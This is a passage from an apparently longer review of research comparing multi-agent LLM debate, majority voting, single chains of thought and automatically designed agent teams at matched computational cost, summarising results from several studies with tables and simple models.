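The same inequality also applies to a single model's reasoning. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) treats every internal reasoning step as another transformation of the original evidence, and argues that longer chains therefore lose information. If that argument settled which method works better, it would count against a long chain of thought as well as a debate. But a model can usually still read the original question while it reasons, so a detail omitted from one step remains in the context.

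*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines information relative to what an observer with limited computation can extract. Unlike ordinary mutual information, this usable information can increase through computation. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) illustrates the difference with a list that contains a single 1 among zeros. The list completely determines where the 1 is, but a program that can inspect only 100 of its 1,000 entries will find the 1 only 10% of the time. Inspecting more entries raises that rate, although the list hasn't changed.

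Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, separate the two sources of error. If $H$ is the information a planner holds, its probability of failure is

$$V(H) + e(H),$$

where $V(H)$ is the lowest failure rate anyone could achieve with that information, and $e(H)$ is the additional failure from using it badly. In one of their examples, a service centre has twelve appointments but regular capacity for only eleven. A critic who rereads the plan can notice that it exceeds capacity, which reduces $e(H)$. If nobody has identified an outside provider for the twelfth appointment, someone has to open another record, which can reduce $V(H)$.

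Debate among agents with the same prompt can't reduce $V(H)$, and neither can voting or a longer chain of thought. All three can reduce $e(H)$, but the data-processing inequality doesn't determine which does so with the least computation. *PACE* acknowledges this and presents the claim that debate is no better than voting with equal computation as a hypothesis to test.

### When the context is too long

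Tran and Kiela's proof assumes that the single agent makes full use of its context, but models often become less accurate as their context grows. Tran and Kiela represent this with a degraded context $\tilde{C}$, the part of the full context $C$ that the model can effectively use. The messages $M$ can't contain more information than $C$, but they can contain more than $\tilde{C}$. An agent that picks out the five relevant facts from a long document might therefore help the next agent more than the document would. In their tests, Tran and Kiela had to mask or replace 70% of the context before a team clearly overtook the single agent.

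Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, model this as a trade-off between two costs. A single agent carries a growing context, which makes each step more likely to fail. A chain of agents can give each step a fresh context, but each handover loses some information. Suppose a task has $L$ steps, each step adds $k$ tokens to the single agent's context, and each fresh agent starts from a summary of $s$ tokens. Let $\lambda$ be the increase in the risk of failure per token of context, and $h$ the risk that each handover adds. (Both risks are on a logarithmic scale, on which small values are close to ordinary probabilities.) If the risk rises linearly with context, the chain of agents is more likely to succeed when

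$$L > \frac{2(h + \lambda s)}{\lambda k}.$$

In their illustration, an agent reconciles the transactions in a ledger. Each transaction adds 400 tokens, a summary takes 300, a handover adds about a 2% risk of failure, and every 10,000 tokens of context add about 5%. The threshold is 21.5 transactions, so one agent should handle up to 21, and a chain with one agent per transaction does better from 22. Giving each agent four or five transactions would be better still because it requires fewer handovers. If context length didn't affect accuracy, the single agent would never do worse than a chain.

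Anchan and Sen then measured the two drawbacks for one model on a ledger task and predicted that a chain of agents, each handling five steps, would outperform a single agent on tasks of about ten steps or more. The chain did better at 20, 50 and 100 steps, but they tested nothing shorter than 20, so the predicted crossover is unconfirmed. In their analysis, the benefit comes from clearing the context. A single agent that periodically summarised its work and started afresh would face the same trade-off, so the result is stronger evidence for shorter contexts than for conversation between agents.

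### When a round of debate lowers accuracy

Communication can also do harm, as it did in AgentVerse when agents abandoned right answers because of wrong feedback. *PACE* gives a simple model of this. In each round, an agent with a wrong answer switches to the right one with probability $a$, and an agent with the right answer switches to a wrong one with probability $b$. If a proportion $p$ of agents are right before the round, the change in that proportion is

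$$\Delta p = (1-p)\,a - p\,b.$$

This is negative when $p$ is above the conformity threshold

$$p^* = \frac{a}{a+b}.$$

Suppose that a round corrects 30% of wrong agents and misleads 10% of right ones. The threshold is then 0.30/0.40, or 75%.

| Right at the start | After one round | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 66.0% | 69.6% | 71.8% |
| 90% | 84.0% | 80.4% | 78.2% |

Debate makes the weaker agents more accurate and the stronger ones less accurate, although both groups are corrected and misled at the same rates. Among 100 agents that start at 90% accuracy, the first round corrects three of the ten that are wrong but misleads nine of the 90 that are right, so the number of right agents falls by six. With more rounds, both groups approach 75% accuracy.

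The model assumes that $a$ and $b$ do not depend on how many other agents are right, but in a real debate, an agent is probably more likely to change its answer if all the others disagree with it. If researchers estimate $a$ and $b$ from one round of a debate, the threshold $p^*$ will be above the starting accuracy exactly when accuracy rose in that round, so comparing the two only restates the result. Agents that ignored each other and drew new answers would also switch in both directions, so to measure influence, researchers need to compare the switching rates with those of agents that receive no messages.

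Average accuracy can also stay the same while the team's final vote gets worse. In the earlier example of five independent votes, each was right 60% of the time and the majority 68%. If five such agents then copy randomly chosen teammates until they all agree, each is still right 60% of the time on average, but the majority vote also falls to 60% because it no longer combines independent answers.

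### Three conditions under which communication could pay

*PACE* suggests that communication might add something when agents hold different evidence, when something outside the models checks their changes, or when the agents are different models that make different errors. It presents these as possibilities to test and doesn't claim that the list is complete.

When the evidence is split among agents, messages can give an agent information it lacks, so the theorem about shared prompts no longer applies. In an extreme case, three agents each hold a random bit, 0 or 1, and have to say whether the sum is odd. Knowing one or two of the bits doesn't help, but all three determine the answer. A vote among agents that each see one bit is no better than guessing.

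The agents still have to mention the right facts and combine them correctly. If an answer depends on ten facts and the agents mention each one independently with probability 0.9, they mention all ten only about 35% of the time. A fair test should also include one agent with all the evidence, unless no single agent could have it. Otherwise, communication may only be fixing a problem that the designer created by splitting the evidence.

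An outside verifier can block harmful changes. Suppose the agents that start at 90% in the table above use a set of tests that accepts 90% of changes from wrong to right but only 10% of changes from right to wrong. The effective rates become $a = 0.27$ and $b = 0.01$, which raises the threshold from 75% to about 96%. One round now improves accuracy to 91.8% instead of lowering it to 84%. Accuracy would rise as long as the tests accepted fewer than 30% of changes from right to wrong. But independent samples can use the same tests, so the baseline needs access to the verifier too. In the Game of 24, for example, checking the chains worked far better than voting over them.

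Different models may make less strongly correlated errors than a single model answering repeatedly. Five answers whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 count as about 1.7 independent answers under the formula for effective sample size, and with a correlation of 0.25 they count as 2.5. Voting benefits from this even when the models don't communicate, so collaboration between different models should be compared with a vote over the same mixture of models, and with the best single model at equal cost. Researchers also have to measure the correlation, because different models can share errors, as they did on the questions about Colombian law.

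Some evidence suggests that teams of different models gain from the conversation itself. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, these teams overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams of identical models. A majority vote over those first answers couldn't have overturned any. *Beyond Solo and Consistency* ran debates between Grok, GPT and Mistral agents, and its new debate method beat voting on every benchmark, even when the votes had enough extra samples to match its cost. Some votes used samples from all three models and others from Grok alone, so neither the extra computation nor the mixture of models fully explains the result.

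## Do communicating agents beat independent samples at equal cost?

In most direct tests, copies of one model that talk to each other perform little or no better than independent samples given a comparable budget. The exceptions include one study of computing costs and some teams that combine different models. The question matters in practice because most debate systems use three to five times as many tokens as a single agent, according to *iMAD* (2025).

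### Counting the votes before the debate

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, compared debate among five copies of a model with a vote over the same copies' first answers. They tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on seven benchmarks, for 14 model-benchmark pairs. In the table, "debate" means the vote after two rounds in which every copy read all the others' answers.

| Tasks | Single answer | Vote of five | Debate |
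|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic and GSM8K (4 pairs) | 78.9% | 92.3% | 81.5% |
| Five other benchmarks (10 pairs) | 62.3% | 67.6% | 67.5% |
| All 14 pairs | 67.0% | 74.7% | 71.5% |

Debate scored 4.5 points higher than a single answer overall but 3.1 points lower than voting, which used only the first part of the same computation. The whole deficit came from the maths tasks, as debate and voting tied on the other benchmarks, which all offer a fixed set of options.

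Voting suits numerical answers, but debate itself also lowered accuracy. On arithmetic, a vote over Qwen's first answers was 99% accurate. Two rounds of debate reduced this to 76%, below the 81.4% for a single answer. Du and colleagues found the opposite on arithmetic with GPT-3.5, so the result may depend on the model or the prompts. Longer debates did worse in Choi and colleagues' tests. Between two rounds and five, Qwen's average fell from 73.8% to 70.5% and Llama's from 69.3% to 67.6%.

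Choi and colleagues explain these results with a model in which agents treat each other's answers purely as votes. Suppose an agent's belief is like an urn with three balls for the right answer and two for wrong ones, so that it answers correctly 60% of the time. It reads five answers from agents like itself and adds a ball for each. On average three of the five are right, which makes six right balls out of ten, still 60%. Chance can raise or lower the agent's accuracy in any round, but the expected value stays the same. Choi and colleagues report that the average accuracy of individual agents was roughly flat from round to round, as the model predicts. But the model assumes that agents can't tell a good argument from a bad one, an ability that advocates of debate rely on.

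They also tried to bias debates towards correct answers. When the program froze the answer of any agent that got the question right, Qwen averaged 82.9% after five rounds, compared with 76.9% for voting. This requires an answer key and gives only the wrong agents more attempts. Independent samples would also improve with the same key. In a version without a key, agents adopted the previous round's majority answer 30% of the time. That version averaged 76.3% at best, slightly below voting.

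With a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, debate and voting scored within half a point of each other on both benchmarks tested. Giving the agents different personas helped debate in one case. On MMLU's professional medicine questions, a team that included a "doctor" and a "psychologist" scored 84.2% after two rounds of debate and 82.4% by voting, a difference of five questions out of 272.

### Dividing a fixed number of thinking tokens

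A single model can also use its whole budget on one long chain of reasoning. Tran and Kiela compared this with teams of agents that shared the same number of thinking tokens. They tested both on questions that require combining several facts, taken from the FRAMES dataset and the four-step portion of the MuSiQue dataset. The models were Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro.

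The study tested five team designs. In two, a planner divided the question among workers, who solved the parts in order in one design and in parallel in the other. A third gave agents roles such as "fact extractor" and "skeptic". The fourth was a debate between two agents. In the fifth, workers answered independently and a judge picked one answer.

With 1,000 thinking tokens, a single agent averaged 41.8% across all models and both datasets, while debate, the best team design, averaged 38.8%. With 10,000 tokens, the single agent's lead over the best team shrank to 0.3 points. With 100 tokens, debate led 37.0% to 29.0%.

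Tran and Kiela conclude that a single agent is best, or statistically tied for best, at every budget except 100 tokens. They use a lenient test for ties, counting systems as tied if their 95% confidence intervals overlap. Even so, their detailed results contain exceptions. On MuSiQue with Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate led by about three points at both 1,000 and 10,000 tokens.

The Gemini results are hard to interpret because Google's interface treats the thinking budget as a guide, not a strict limit. The token counts it reports also don't match the reasoning it returns. With a budget of 10,000 tokens, it reported an average of 1,687 thinking tokens for Gemini 2.5 Flash on MuSiQue, but the visible reasoning came to only about 359. The visible text was almost as long with a budget of 1,000. A team makes several calls, so it can get more reasoning out of the same nominal budget. Tran and Kiela could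 match the budgets they requested but not the computation Gemini used.

They could count and cut off the tokens of the two open models, so it is useful to average those separately:

| Thinking-token budget | Open models: one agent | Open models: debate | Gemini: one agent | Gemini: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 26.3% | 28.4% | 31.8% | 45.6% |
| 1,000 | 34.2% | 29.1% | 49.4% | 48.4% |
| 10,000 | 35.2% | 32.2% | 50.1% | 51.8% |

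On the open models, one agent scored five points higher than debate at 1,000 tokens and three points higher at 10,000. On Gemini, the two scored about the same. Most of debate's advantage at 100 tokens comes from Gemini, where token use didn't stay within the limit. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the interface reported 84 thinking tokens for one agent and more than 300 for a debate.

At high budgets, even the open models used different numbers of tokens alone and in debate. With 10,000 tokens available on FRAMES, Qwen stopped after about 1,300 when it worked alone, while the debaters used about 4,100. The single agent did slightly better with about a third of the tokens, but the experiment doesn't show how it would have done if it had used all 10,000. Asking a single agent to consider several interpretations before answering raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's MuSiQue score from 33.1% to 35.4% at 1,000 tokens,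 but lowered Qwen's from 26.0% to 23.1%.

Out of 1,175 MuSiQue questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash working alone got 124 right that the team solving steps in order got wrong, and the reverse happened on 72. The team's reasoning mentioned about twice as many people, places and other entities as the single agent's. This sometimes helped the team find the answer, but it also led the team away from the question. In 23 of the 124 cases that only the single agent got right, the team's reasoning included the correct answer but its final response did not.

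A team beat the single agent when Tran and Kiela damaged the context, but they did this in an unusual way, by corrupting the reasoning the model had just written and then prompting it for an answer. With 70% of the tokens replaced at random, the team scored 22.5% and the single agent 20.0%. When they added 30 irrelevant sentences, which is closer to what happens with real documents, the single agent scored 25.6% and the team 23.3%.

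### What nine studies show together

*PACE* combines 516 multi-agent configurations from nine studies, including the two above. Five of the studies compared teams with both a single greedy answer and a sampled baseline such as a vote. The team beat the greedy answer in 123 of these comparisons, but in 53 of those it failed to beat the sampled baseline. Most of those 53 wins over the greedy answer were narrow, and only 15 were large enough to distinguish from chance.

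Teams scored 4.2 points lower on average than baselines that used several samples or a matched budget, and they scored no higher in 74% of these comparisons. On average, they trailed sampled baselines by 5.1 points and budget-matched baselines by 1.2. The smaller gap comes from only two studies, Tran and Kiela's and Kim and colleagues', so it doesn't show that matching budgets helps teams.

More than a third of the configurations come from *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025), which tested five debate methods on nine benchmarks with four models, using about six calls per question. No method significantly beat a single chain of thought in more than 20% of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark. Self-consistency usually did best where it could be used. With GPT-4o-mini on MMLU, self-consistency scored 82.1%, a single chain of thought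 80.7%, and Du and colleagues' debate method 74.7%.

Part of this gap probably comes from the prompts. Two of the five debate methods, including Du and colleagues', lacked the instruction to reason step by step that the baselines had. That instruction alone raised GPT-4o-mini's single-answer score on MMLU from 65.3% to 80.7%, and Zhang, Cui and colleagues found that it improved debates too. Their main comparison therefore understates what debate can do. Excluding their study changes *PACE*'s mean difference from −4.2 points to −2.9.

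One of their transcripts shows agents changing their answers for little reason. Asked what someone having fun feels, two agents chose "pleasure" and one chose "laughter". After reading each other's answers, all three switched, which changed the majority answer from "pleasure" to "laughter".

Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2023) were more optimistic about debate in *Should we be going MAD?*, although it didn't reliably beat self-consistency in their tests. Its accuracy depended heavily on its settings, and after they adjusted how much agents should agree with each other, debate could beat every other method they tried. Such tuning can also make a design look better when it isn't. *PACE* simulated a choice among 20 team designs, none with a real advantage, and the usual way of choosing a winner still reported a gain about 25% of the time. A stricter procedure reduced this to 2%.

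The nine studies are not a representative sample. *PACE* selected the first five without a search protocol, and six of the nine are sceptical audits of multi-agent methods. A systematic review, *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), covers 141 studies of debate alone. The nine studies' results also vary considerably. If a baseline scores 70%, *PACE*'s statistical model predicts that teams in a new study would average between about 58% and 73%.

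How *PACE* classifies methods also affects its results. All eight studies with a sampled or matched baseline have negative means, but Tran and Kiela's is negative only if it includes the team that solves steps in order. By *PACE*'s own definitions, that design is closer to one long chain of thought. Without it, the study's mean rises from −0.7 points to +0.2, because debate did so well at 100 tokens.

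### Debate at a measured token cost

*PACE* also includes a new experiment with Llama 3.1 8B on 250 MMLU-Pro questions. Five copies of the model debated for three rounds and scored 56.7%, using 19,571 tokens per question. A vote over 16 independent samples scored 58.1%, using 13,982. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 6.5 points in favour of voting to 3.5 in favour of debate, which rules out a large benefit from this kind of debate but not a small one. Mixture-of-agents did clearly worse, scoring 7.2 points below voting for the same number of tokens.

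Debate also made agreement less informative. After debating, all five agents gave the same wrong answer on 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent samples. Someone who accepts answers whenever they are unanimous would therefore accept many more wrong answers from debate than from independent samples.

The experiment included a placebo debate, in which agents read responses to unrelated questions, to test whether the content of the messages mattered. It scored 55.0%, only 1.7 points below the real debate. Voting over the debaters' first answers without discussion would have used 78% fewer tokens and scored an estimated 0.8 points lower than the real debate, a difference well within the margin of error.

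### When each agent sees part of the evidence

Communication should be more useful when agents have different evidence. *PACE* tested this with a Hidden Profile task, which psychologists have used to study how human groups share information. Five agents choose among four candidates. All the agents see four criteria that favour a wrong candidate. Six more criteria favour the right one, but each agent sees only two of them.

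| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Vote over 5 answers, each from partial evidence | 7.7% | 3,965 |
| Vote over 30 answers, each from partial evidence | 1.0% | 23,002 |
| Debate | 18.2% | 23,604 |
| Placebo debate | 24.8% | 34,819 |
| Random guessing | 25.0% | none |
| One agent with all the evidence, one answer | 92.5% | 777 |

Debate beat voting by 17 points at almost the same cost. Adding votes made the results worse because most agents initially preferred the wrong candidate. But debate still did worse than both random guessing and the placebo.

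The agents shared all their private clues in only 6% of puzzles. When an agent and its four teammates all initially chose the wrong candidate, the agent switched only 4.4% of the time in a real debate, compared with 63% after reading irrelevant messages. Some of debate's advantage over voting may therefore come from getting agents to change their first choices, rather than from sharing evidence.

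A small reasoning model had the same problem. A 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 solved none of 50 puzzles when the evidence was split among agents and all of them when it had the full evidence. About 94% of its text was private reasoning, which the other agents couldn't read. Larger models might share evidence better, but here one agent with all the evidence did far better than the debate while using about 3% as many tokens.

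### A study in which teams came out ahead

In a paper at the student research workshop of ACL 2026, a language-technology conference, Wunderlich and colleagues found a modest advantage for teams. Their study is the only one of *PACE*'s nine with a positive mean, at +2.0 points. They plotted accuracy against estimated computing time for many settings of each method, then identified the Pareto front, the settings that no other setting beats on both measures.

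When Wunderlich and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B on MMLU-Pro, self-consistency peaked at 68.7%, debate reached 70.0% with four agents and two rounds, and mixture-of-agents reached 71.4% with five proposers and four layers. All three results stayed within about 20 times the cost of one chain of thought. Mixture-of-agents kept improving up to this setting, the largest tested. For budgets of up to three times the cost of one chain, Wunderlich and colleagues recommend self-consistency.

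These leads are small compared with each score's margin of error of about three points. Debate and mixture-of-agents also had two settings to vary, such as the number of agents and the number of rounds, while self-consistency had only one, so the multi-agent methods had more chances to get a high score by luck. But similar settings gave similar results, and the advantage also appeared on a second benchmark and with an 8-billion-parameter model, so chance is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

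How cost is measured may also matter. Graphics processors can process a long prompt much faster than they can generate the same amount of text, so methods with long prompts compare better when cost is measured in time rather than tokens. This could help explain why mixture-of-agents beat voting here but lost to it on the same benchmark in *PACE*'s experiment. The larger model may also have been better at combining answers.

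### Teams of different models

Most of the agents discussed so far were copies of one model. Zhang, Cui and colleagues also ran debates in which each call went at random to GPT-4o-mini or Llama 3.1 70B. With Du and colleagues' form of debate, these mixed debates averaged 76.7% over nine benchmarks, compared with 74.3% for debates with only GPT-4o-mini and 69.9% for debates with only Llama.

The mixed debate used about six times as many calls as a single chain of thought but did not beat its stronger member, GPT-4o-mini, which averaged 77.0% alone with one chain. The mixture also beat the two models' single-chain average of 72.5%, but a user would normally choose the better model.

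Weak members can also make a team worse. When Wunderlich and colleagues replaced two of the five 70-billion-parameter proposers in their mixture-of-agents with 8-billion-parameter ones, accuracy fell from 71.4% to 67.5%. The three large proposers without the small ones scored 70.1%. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) reports that debate can lower accuracy even when the stronger models outnumber the weaker ones.

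The evidence for mixed teams is better in error detection. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025), pairs of models decided whether a response from GPT-4 contained a mistake. The two models often missed different mistakes. A judge that always sided with whichever model was right would have made 18% to 77% fewer errors than the better model alone, depending on the pair and the task.

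The study compared three kinds of debate. In competitive debate, each model defends an assigned answer. In consensus debate, the models try to agree. In collaborative debate, each model points out evidence the other missed, concedes correct points and admits weaknesses in its own case before a judge decides. The models debate only if their first answers differ.

The table gives $F_2$ scores averaged over ten runs. Here $F_2 = 5PR/(4P+R)$, where $P$ is the share of flagged responses that contain mistakes and $R$ is the share of responses with mistakes that the system flags. The score gives more weight to $R$. The first model in each pair also acts as the judge.

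| Pair | Better model alone | Competitive | Consensus | Collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B | 81.0 | 62.1 | 82.1 | 83.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini and Mistral Small | 81.0 | 42.9 | 76.9 | 79.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral Small | 77.3 | 60.8 | 77.2 | 79.8 |

Collaborative debate beat the better model in two of these pairs, but not when GPT-4o-mini was paired with the much weaker Mistral Small. In competitive debates, models often invented evidence or overstated their case. In consensus debates, a stronger model sometimes gave up a correct judgement to reach agreement.

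Extra computation doesn't seem to explain the gain. At about 14,700 tokens per response, collaborative debate between GPT-4o-mini and Llama beat a vote over 14 samples from either model. It also beat a vote over samples from both models, whose score levelled off at about 82 even with 28 calls. But a program also checked that the debaters' quotations appeared in the text. The votes lacked this outside verification, which may account for some of the difference.

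The advantage didn't carry over to easier maths. With 16 calls per GSM8K problem, a mixed team of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B scored 90.6%, and Qwen alone scored 90.8%. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the team solved six and Qwen alone solved four, a difference too small to tell a real gain from luck.

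## Do automatically designed teams do more than vote?

People designed nearly all the teams in these comparisons, so a debate might lose to a vote just because of a poor design. GPTSwarm raised the hope that an algorithm could find better teams by learning which agents should exchange messages. Later systems can also change the agents' prompts, their number and the order in which they work. So far, the designs these systems find usually score no higher than a vote over independent samples, and many of the designs are such votes.

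### How the search works

ADAS, which Shengran Hu, Cong Lu and Jeff Clune introduced in 2024, treats an agent as a computer program that takes a question and calls a model to answer it. Another model, the "meta-agent", writes these programs:

1. The search starts with an archive of hand-written agents, such as self-consistency and debate, and their scores on some validation questions.
2. The meta-agent reads the archive and writes a new program.
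3. The system fixes any errors, runs the program on the validation questions and adds it to the archive with its score.
4. After about 30 repetitions of steps 2 and 3, the system keeps the program with the highest score.

AFlow searches a tree in which every node is a complete workflow. In each round, it picks a promising workflow, has a model revise it based on the workflow's mistakes, and scores the revision on validation questions. Like DPTS, it uses Monte Carlo tree search, but it searches for a general way of solving problems instead of the solution to one problem.

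MaAS chooses a design for each question. A controller picks up to four layers of operators from a menu that includes a direct answer, a chain of thought, a vote and a round of self-criticism. Training rewards the controller for correct answers and penalises it for cost, so ideally easy questions get one call and hard ones get several.

### Six systems against a vote of five

Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, compared these systems and three others with self-consistency over five samples. DyLAN starts with a pool of agents in different roles and keeps those a model ranks highest. MAS-Zero designs new teams for every question and has a verifier model choose among their answers. MAS-Orchestra uses a coordinator, trained by reinforcement learning, to decide which kinds of agent to call. Four of the study's ten authors had helped build MAS-Orchestra,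 so they had no obvious reason to want such systems to fail.

The experiments covered four models and four benchmarks. HLE-Maths contains graduate-level problems from Humanity's Last Exam, and SWE-bench Lite is related to SWE-bench Verified but smaller. BrowseComp-Plus questions require combining evidence from a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. The table gives the GPT-5 results, and its total costs include the search for a design.

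| System | GPQA-Diamond | HLE-Maths | SWE-bench Lite | BrowseComp-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chain of thought | 87.1%, $7 | 29.9%, $34 | 43.9%, $15 | 83.3%, $13 |
| Vote of five | 87.4%, $46 | 33.9%, $116 | 57.1%, $286 | 83.9%, $67 |
| DyLAN | 82.3%, $38 | 35.5%, $115 | 56.0%, $227 | 76.2%, $46 |
| MAS-Zero | 86.8%, $637 | 38.2%, $1,288 | 45.5%, $998 | 71.6%, $1,370 |
| ADAS | 85.2%, $832 | 34.6%, $847 | 27.2%, $125 | 67.6%, $650 |
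| AFlow | 84.1%, $275 | 32.7%, $785 | 39.1%, $998 | 75.8%, $190 |
| MaAS | 87.0%, $39 | 35.3%, $221 | 32.7%, $95 | 81.6%, $126 |
| MAS-Orchestra | 85.5%, $42 | 37.6%, $147 | 41.8%, $84 | 77.9%, $87 |

The automatic systems beat the vote in five of these 24 comparisons, all on HLE-Maths. MAS-Orchestra gained 3.7 points there, or about six of the 168 questions, at 27% higher cost. MAS-Zero gained 4.3 points at eleven times the cost. Gemini 2.5 Pro also scored higher on HLE-Maths with some of the systems than with voting. With DyLAN, for example, it scored 32.1%, compared with 26.2% with voting, though in a single run.

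The cost of the designed teams varied much more than Jwalapuram and colleagues' summary of up to ten times that of voting suggests. With GPT-4o on BrowseComp-Plus, MAS-Zero cost over 20 times as much as voting. DyLAN often cost less than voting, and on GPQA-Diamond it was sometimes more accurate too. With gpt-oss-120b, it scored 75.7% on that benchmark, compared with 71.5% for voting, at about half the cost. Voting wasn't always good value either. With GPT-5, it gained less than a point over a single chain on GPQA-Diamond and BrowseComp-Plus, at five or six times the cost.

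The comparison favours voting in two ways. First, the voting scores are the best from several sets of runs, while most of the teams' scores are averages. Second, the cost of each search for a team design is spread over fewer than 300 test questions, whereas over a million questions it would add very little to the cost of each. AFlow made about 3,200 attempts before it reached the test, because it ran 20 rounds and tested each design five times on 32 validation questions.

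Choosing the best baseline score could explain a loss of a point or two, but not ADAS's 16-point loss on BrowseComp-Plus. The large losses on SWE-bench Lite are harder to interpret, because it isn't clear what a majority vote among five code edits means.

*PACE*, which notes the same bias in the baseline, re-examined 107 configurations from the study. In 75 of them, the team did no better than a baseline that used no more resources. It did better in seven, and the result was undetermined in the other 25. On average, the teams scored 4.1 points below voting and 0.7 points below a single chain.

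### What the systems had built

Jwalapuram and colleagues also found that half of AFlow's 14 final workflows ran one prompt three times and combined the answers, which is just self-consistency with three samples. Four of these seven scored below the vote of five. AFlow produced so many votes partly because the researchers gave it only three operators: a free-form prompt, a chain of thought and a step that combines answers. It could have used a free-form prompt to create a critic, but a vote was the easiest thing to build with these operators.

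DyLAN's four agents agreed immediately on about 70% of questions with GPT-4o and on more than 90% with GPT-5. When they all agree, there is nothing to discuss and DyLAN works like a vote of four, which probably explains its low cost. The agents' roles didn't seem to matter. On GPQA-Diamond, a team of general assistants scored 54.4% and a team that included a physicist, a chemist and a biologist scored 53.4%, a difference of less than two questions.

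For each question, MAS-Zero first collects answers from a single chain, a vote, a self-critical agent and a debate, then designs five teams. As the verifier, GPT-4o chose the single chain's answer more than 45% of the time. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-5 chose an answer from the designed teams more than 15% of the time. Jwalapuram and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards whatever comes first in the prompt. The early answers may also have been good enough already, and shuffling the order would help separate the two explanations.

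The systems that choose operators for each question adapted poorly. On BrowseComp-Plus, 74% of MaAS's choices with GPT-5 were direct answers, and it averaged 1.4 calls per question. On GPQA-Diamond, it spread its choices fairly evenly among all the available operators. If GPT-5 gets a question right whichever operators are used, every design receives the same reward for accuracy, and the controller can learn only from differences in cost. MAS-Orchestra used debate for 85% of its choices on GPQA-Diamond but only 79% on HLE-Maths, although HLE-Maths is much harder.

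ADAS's validation scores often peaked early in the search and then fell, which suggests that the winning design won by luck. On 32 validation questions, the score of a design that is truly 85% accurate has a standard error of 6.3 points. If 30 such designs had independent scores, the highest score would average about 96%, even though all the designs were equally good. The original ADAS results on ARC, a set of visual puzzles, have a related problem, because ADAS's developers confirmed to Jwalapuram and colleagues that they had scored every candidate on the test questions and reported the highest score.

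### A finance task made for teams

Perhaps these benchmarks don't suit teams. To test this, Jwalapuram and colleagues generated 588 finance problems that split naturally into parts. Each problem contains a month of share prices and a list of trades by two to six investors. Every investor also has one incomplete trade, such as a sale with no recorded purchase. The model has to find the dates on which the missing purchase or sale would have met a profit target. If an investor sold ten shares at $100 and needs a profit of $50, the purchase price must have been $95 or less. The answer is the investor with the earliest (or latest) suitable date.

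They also designed a team for this task by hand. One agent turns the question into a structured list of investors and targets. A Python program then sends each investor's case to one agent that extracts the relevant prices and trades and another that does the calculations. The program handles all the investors at the same time, compares the resulting dates and names the winner.

| System, using GPT-5 | Accuracy | Total cost |
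|---|---|---|
| One chain of thought | 48.5% | $147 |
| Vote of five | 57.0% | $478 |
| DyLAN | 61.3% | $1,190 |
| MAS-Orchestra | 63.0% | $910 |
| MAS-Zero | 33.8% | $9,239 |
| Hand-designed team | 96.5% | $555 |

The project page for *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* gives a slightly different rise, from 49.1% to 96.7%. By either set of figures, the hand-designed team solved nearly every problem for about the price of a vote. DyLAN and MAS-Orchestra beat the vote by 4.3 and 6.0 points but cost two to two and a half times as much. MAS-Orchestra's $910 would have paid for a vote with nine or ten samples instead of five, which the study didn't test.

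The results for weaker models provide little evidence about teams. GPT-4o scored between 13% and 23% with every method, below the roughly 25% expected from naming an investor at random, given the mix of problems. With gpt-oss-120b, the hand-designed team scored 36.1% and voting scored 26.1%, and the team cost about a third as much as voting.

It isn't clear how much of GPT-5's 39.5-point gain comes from the Python program, which keeps track of the investors, gives each agent only the facts it needs and makes the final comparison without error. The program can't be enough by itself, because GPT-4o scored only 22.6% with it. The models still have to extract the right prices and do the arithmetic. But the voting baseline had neither the program nor a prepared plan, and no experiment tested either one separately. A single GPT-5 agent with the same plan and a Python tool might have done as well.

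The agents in this team don't discuss anything. If the program called one model for each step in turn, with the same short prompts, the answers should take longer but be about as accurate. The result is good evidence that dividing a task helps when a person has already worked out how to divide it, as in Besta and colleagues' sorting example, but weak evidence that conversation between agents helps.

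### Prompts or topology?

*Multi-Agent Design*, by researchers at Google and the University of Cambridge, presents a more successful search method called MASS, which tunes both the prompts and the arrangement of agents. An automatic optimiser tries different instructions and worked examples, first for a single agent and then for small building blocks such as a debate or a reviewer. MASS then tries ten ways of combining the most useful blocks, and finally tunes the prompts again for the whole team. The table gives Gemini 1.5 Pro's average score on eight reading, maths and coding tasks after each stage.

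| Stage | Average score |
|---|---|
| One agent, original prompt | 63.5 |
| One agent, tuned prompt | 68.0 |
| Best building block, tuned prompts | 74.2 |
| Best combination of blocks | 77.3 |
| Prompts tuned again for the whole team | 78.8 |

Tuning prompts alone added about six points (the first and last gains), and searching over combinations added about three. The other six points came from changing the prompts and the arrangement together, so that gain doesn't show which matters more. Some of it probably came from letting agents run their code on sample test cases, which they could do at this stage, when the MBPP score rose from 67.0% to 80.3%.

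On both MATH and DROP, MASS chose voting and found a better prompt for it. For MATH, it chose nine agents that answer independently and vote. This design scored 84.7%, while ordinary self-consistency with nine samples scored 77.3%, so the whole difference comes from the prompt. For DROP, which tests reading and simple arithmetic, MASS chose a vote of five and scored 90.5, while nine samples with the original prompt scored 74.1.

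For questions that combine facts from several documents, however, it chose votes that included one or two rounds of debate. For coding, it mostly chose to write a single solution and revise it up to four times using the results of running the code. A vote with equally well-tuned prompts would be a stronger baseline for these tasks than the untuned vote in the main comparison.

### What a search costs

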